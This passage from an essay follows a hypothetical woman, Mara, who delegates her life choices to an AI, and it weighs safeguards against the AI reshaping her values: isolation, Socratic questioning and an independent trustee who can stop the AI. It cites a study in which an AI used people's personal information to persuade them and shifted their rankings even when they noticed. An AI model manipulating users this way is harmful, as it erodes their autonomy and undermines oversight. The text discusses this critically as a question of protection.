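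She could also limit who influences the weights, perhaps by spending a month away from the AI and the company's sales staff before writing anything. A warning label probably wouldn't be enough. In the experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people noticed when an AI was using their personal context to persuade them, but their rankings of the options still moved towards the AI's. The paper recommends strengthening people's ability to evaluate competing arguments before the persuasion starts, and letting them inspect and remove the personal information the AI uses.

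A month of isolation would cut Mara off from the people who know most about delegated life, including satisfied customers. Her sister would still have opinions, and might not want to lose Mara's company. Koralus suggests building AI that asks open-ended, Socratic questions instead of steering people towards an answer. Such an AI could give Mara some help, but its designers would influence which questions it asked. A month of questions about loneliness in old age might lead her to choose a different weight than a month of questions about freedom would.

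The third safeguard is a later review by someone the AI has not shaped. Mara could give her written weights to a trustee who had never used the system and would question her every year. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing people's choices in a fixed setting when researchers can't observe their preferences directly. The trustee could present the same imaginary decisions each time, such as whether to accept a job in another city, and see how much her answers had changed. The trustee couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the change was good, and would also need to see what the AI had been doing.

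A review would protect Mara only if the trustee could stop the AI, so the delegation couldn't be permanent. The review would also give another person power over her ends. If *k* had reached 20 and she still valued independence at 6, a trustee who personally disliked managed lives might end the delegation and leave her 14 points worse off by the values she then held. Suitable trustees might also become scarce if most people used the same AI. A trustee with narrower powers could suspend the AI for six months and then let Mara decide. But after ten years of delegation, she might struggle to run her own life during those six months and go back to the AI for that reason alone.
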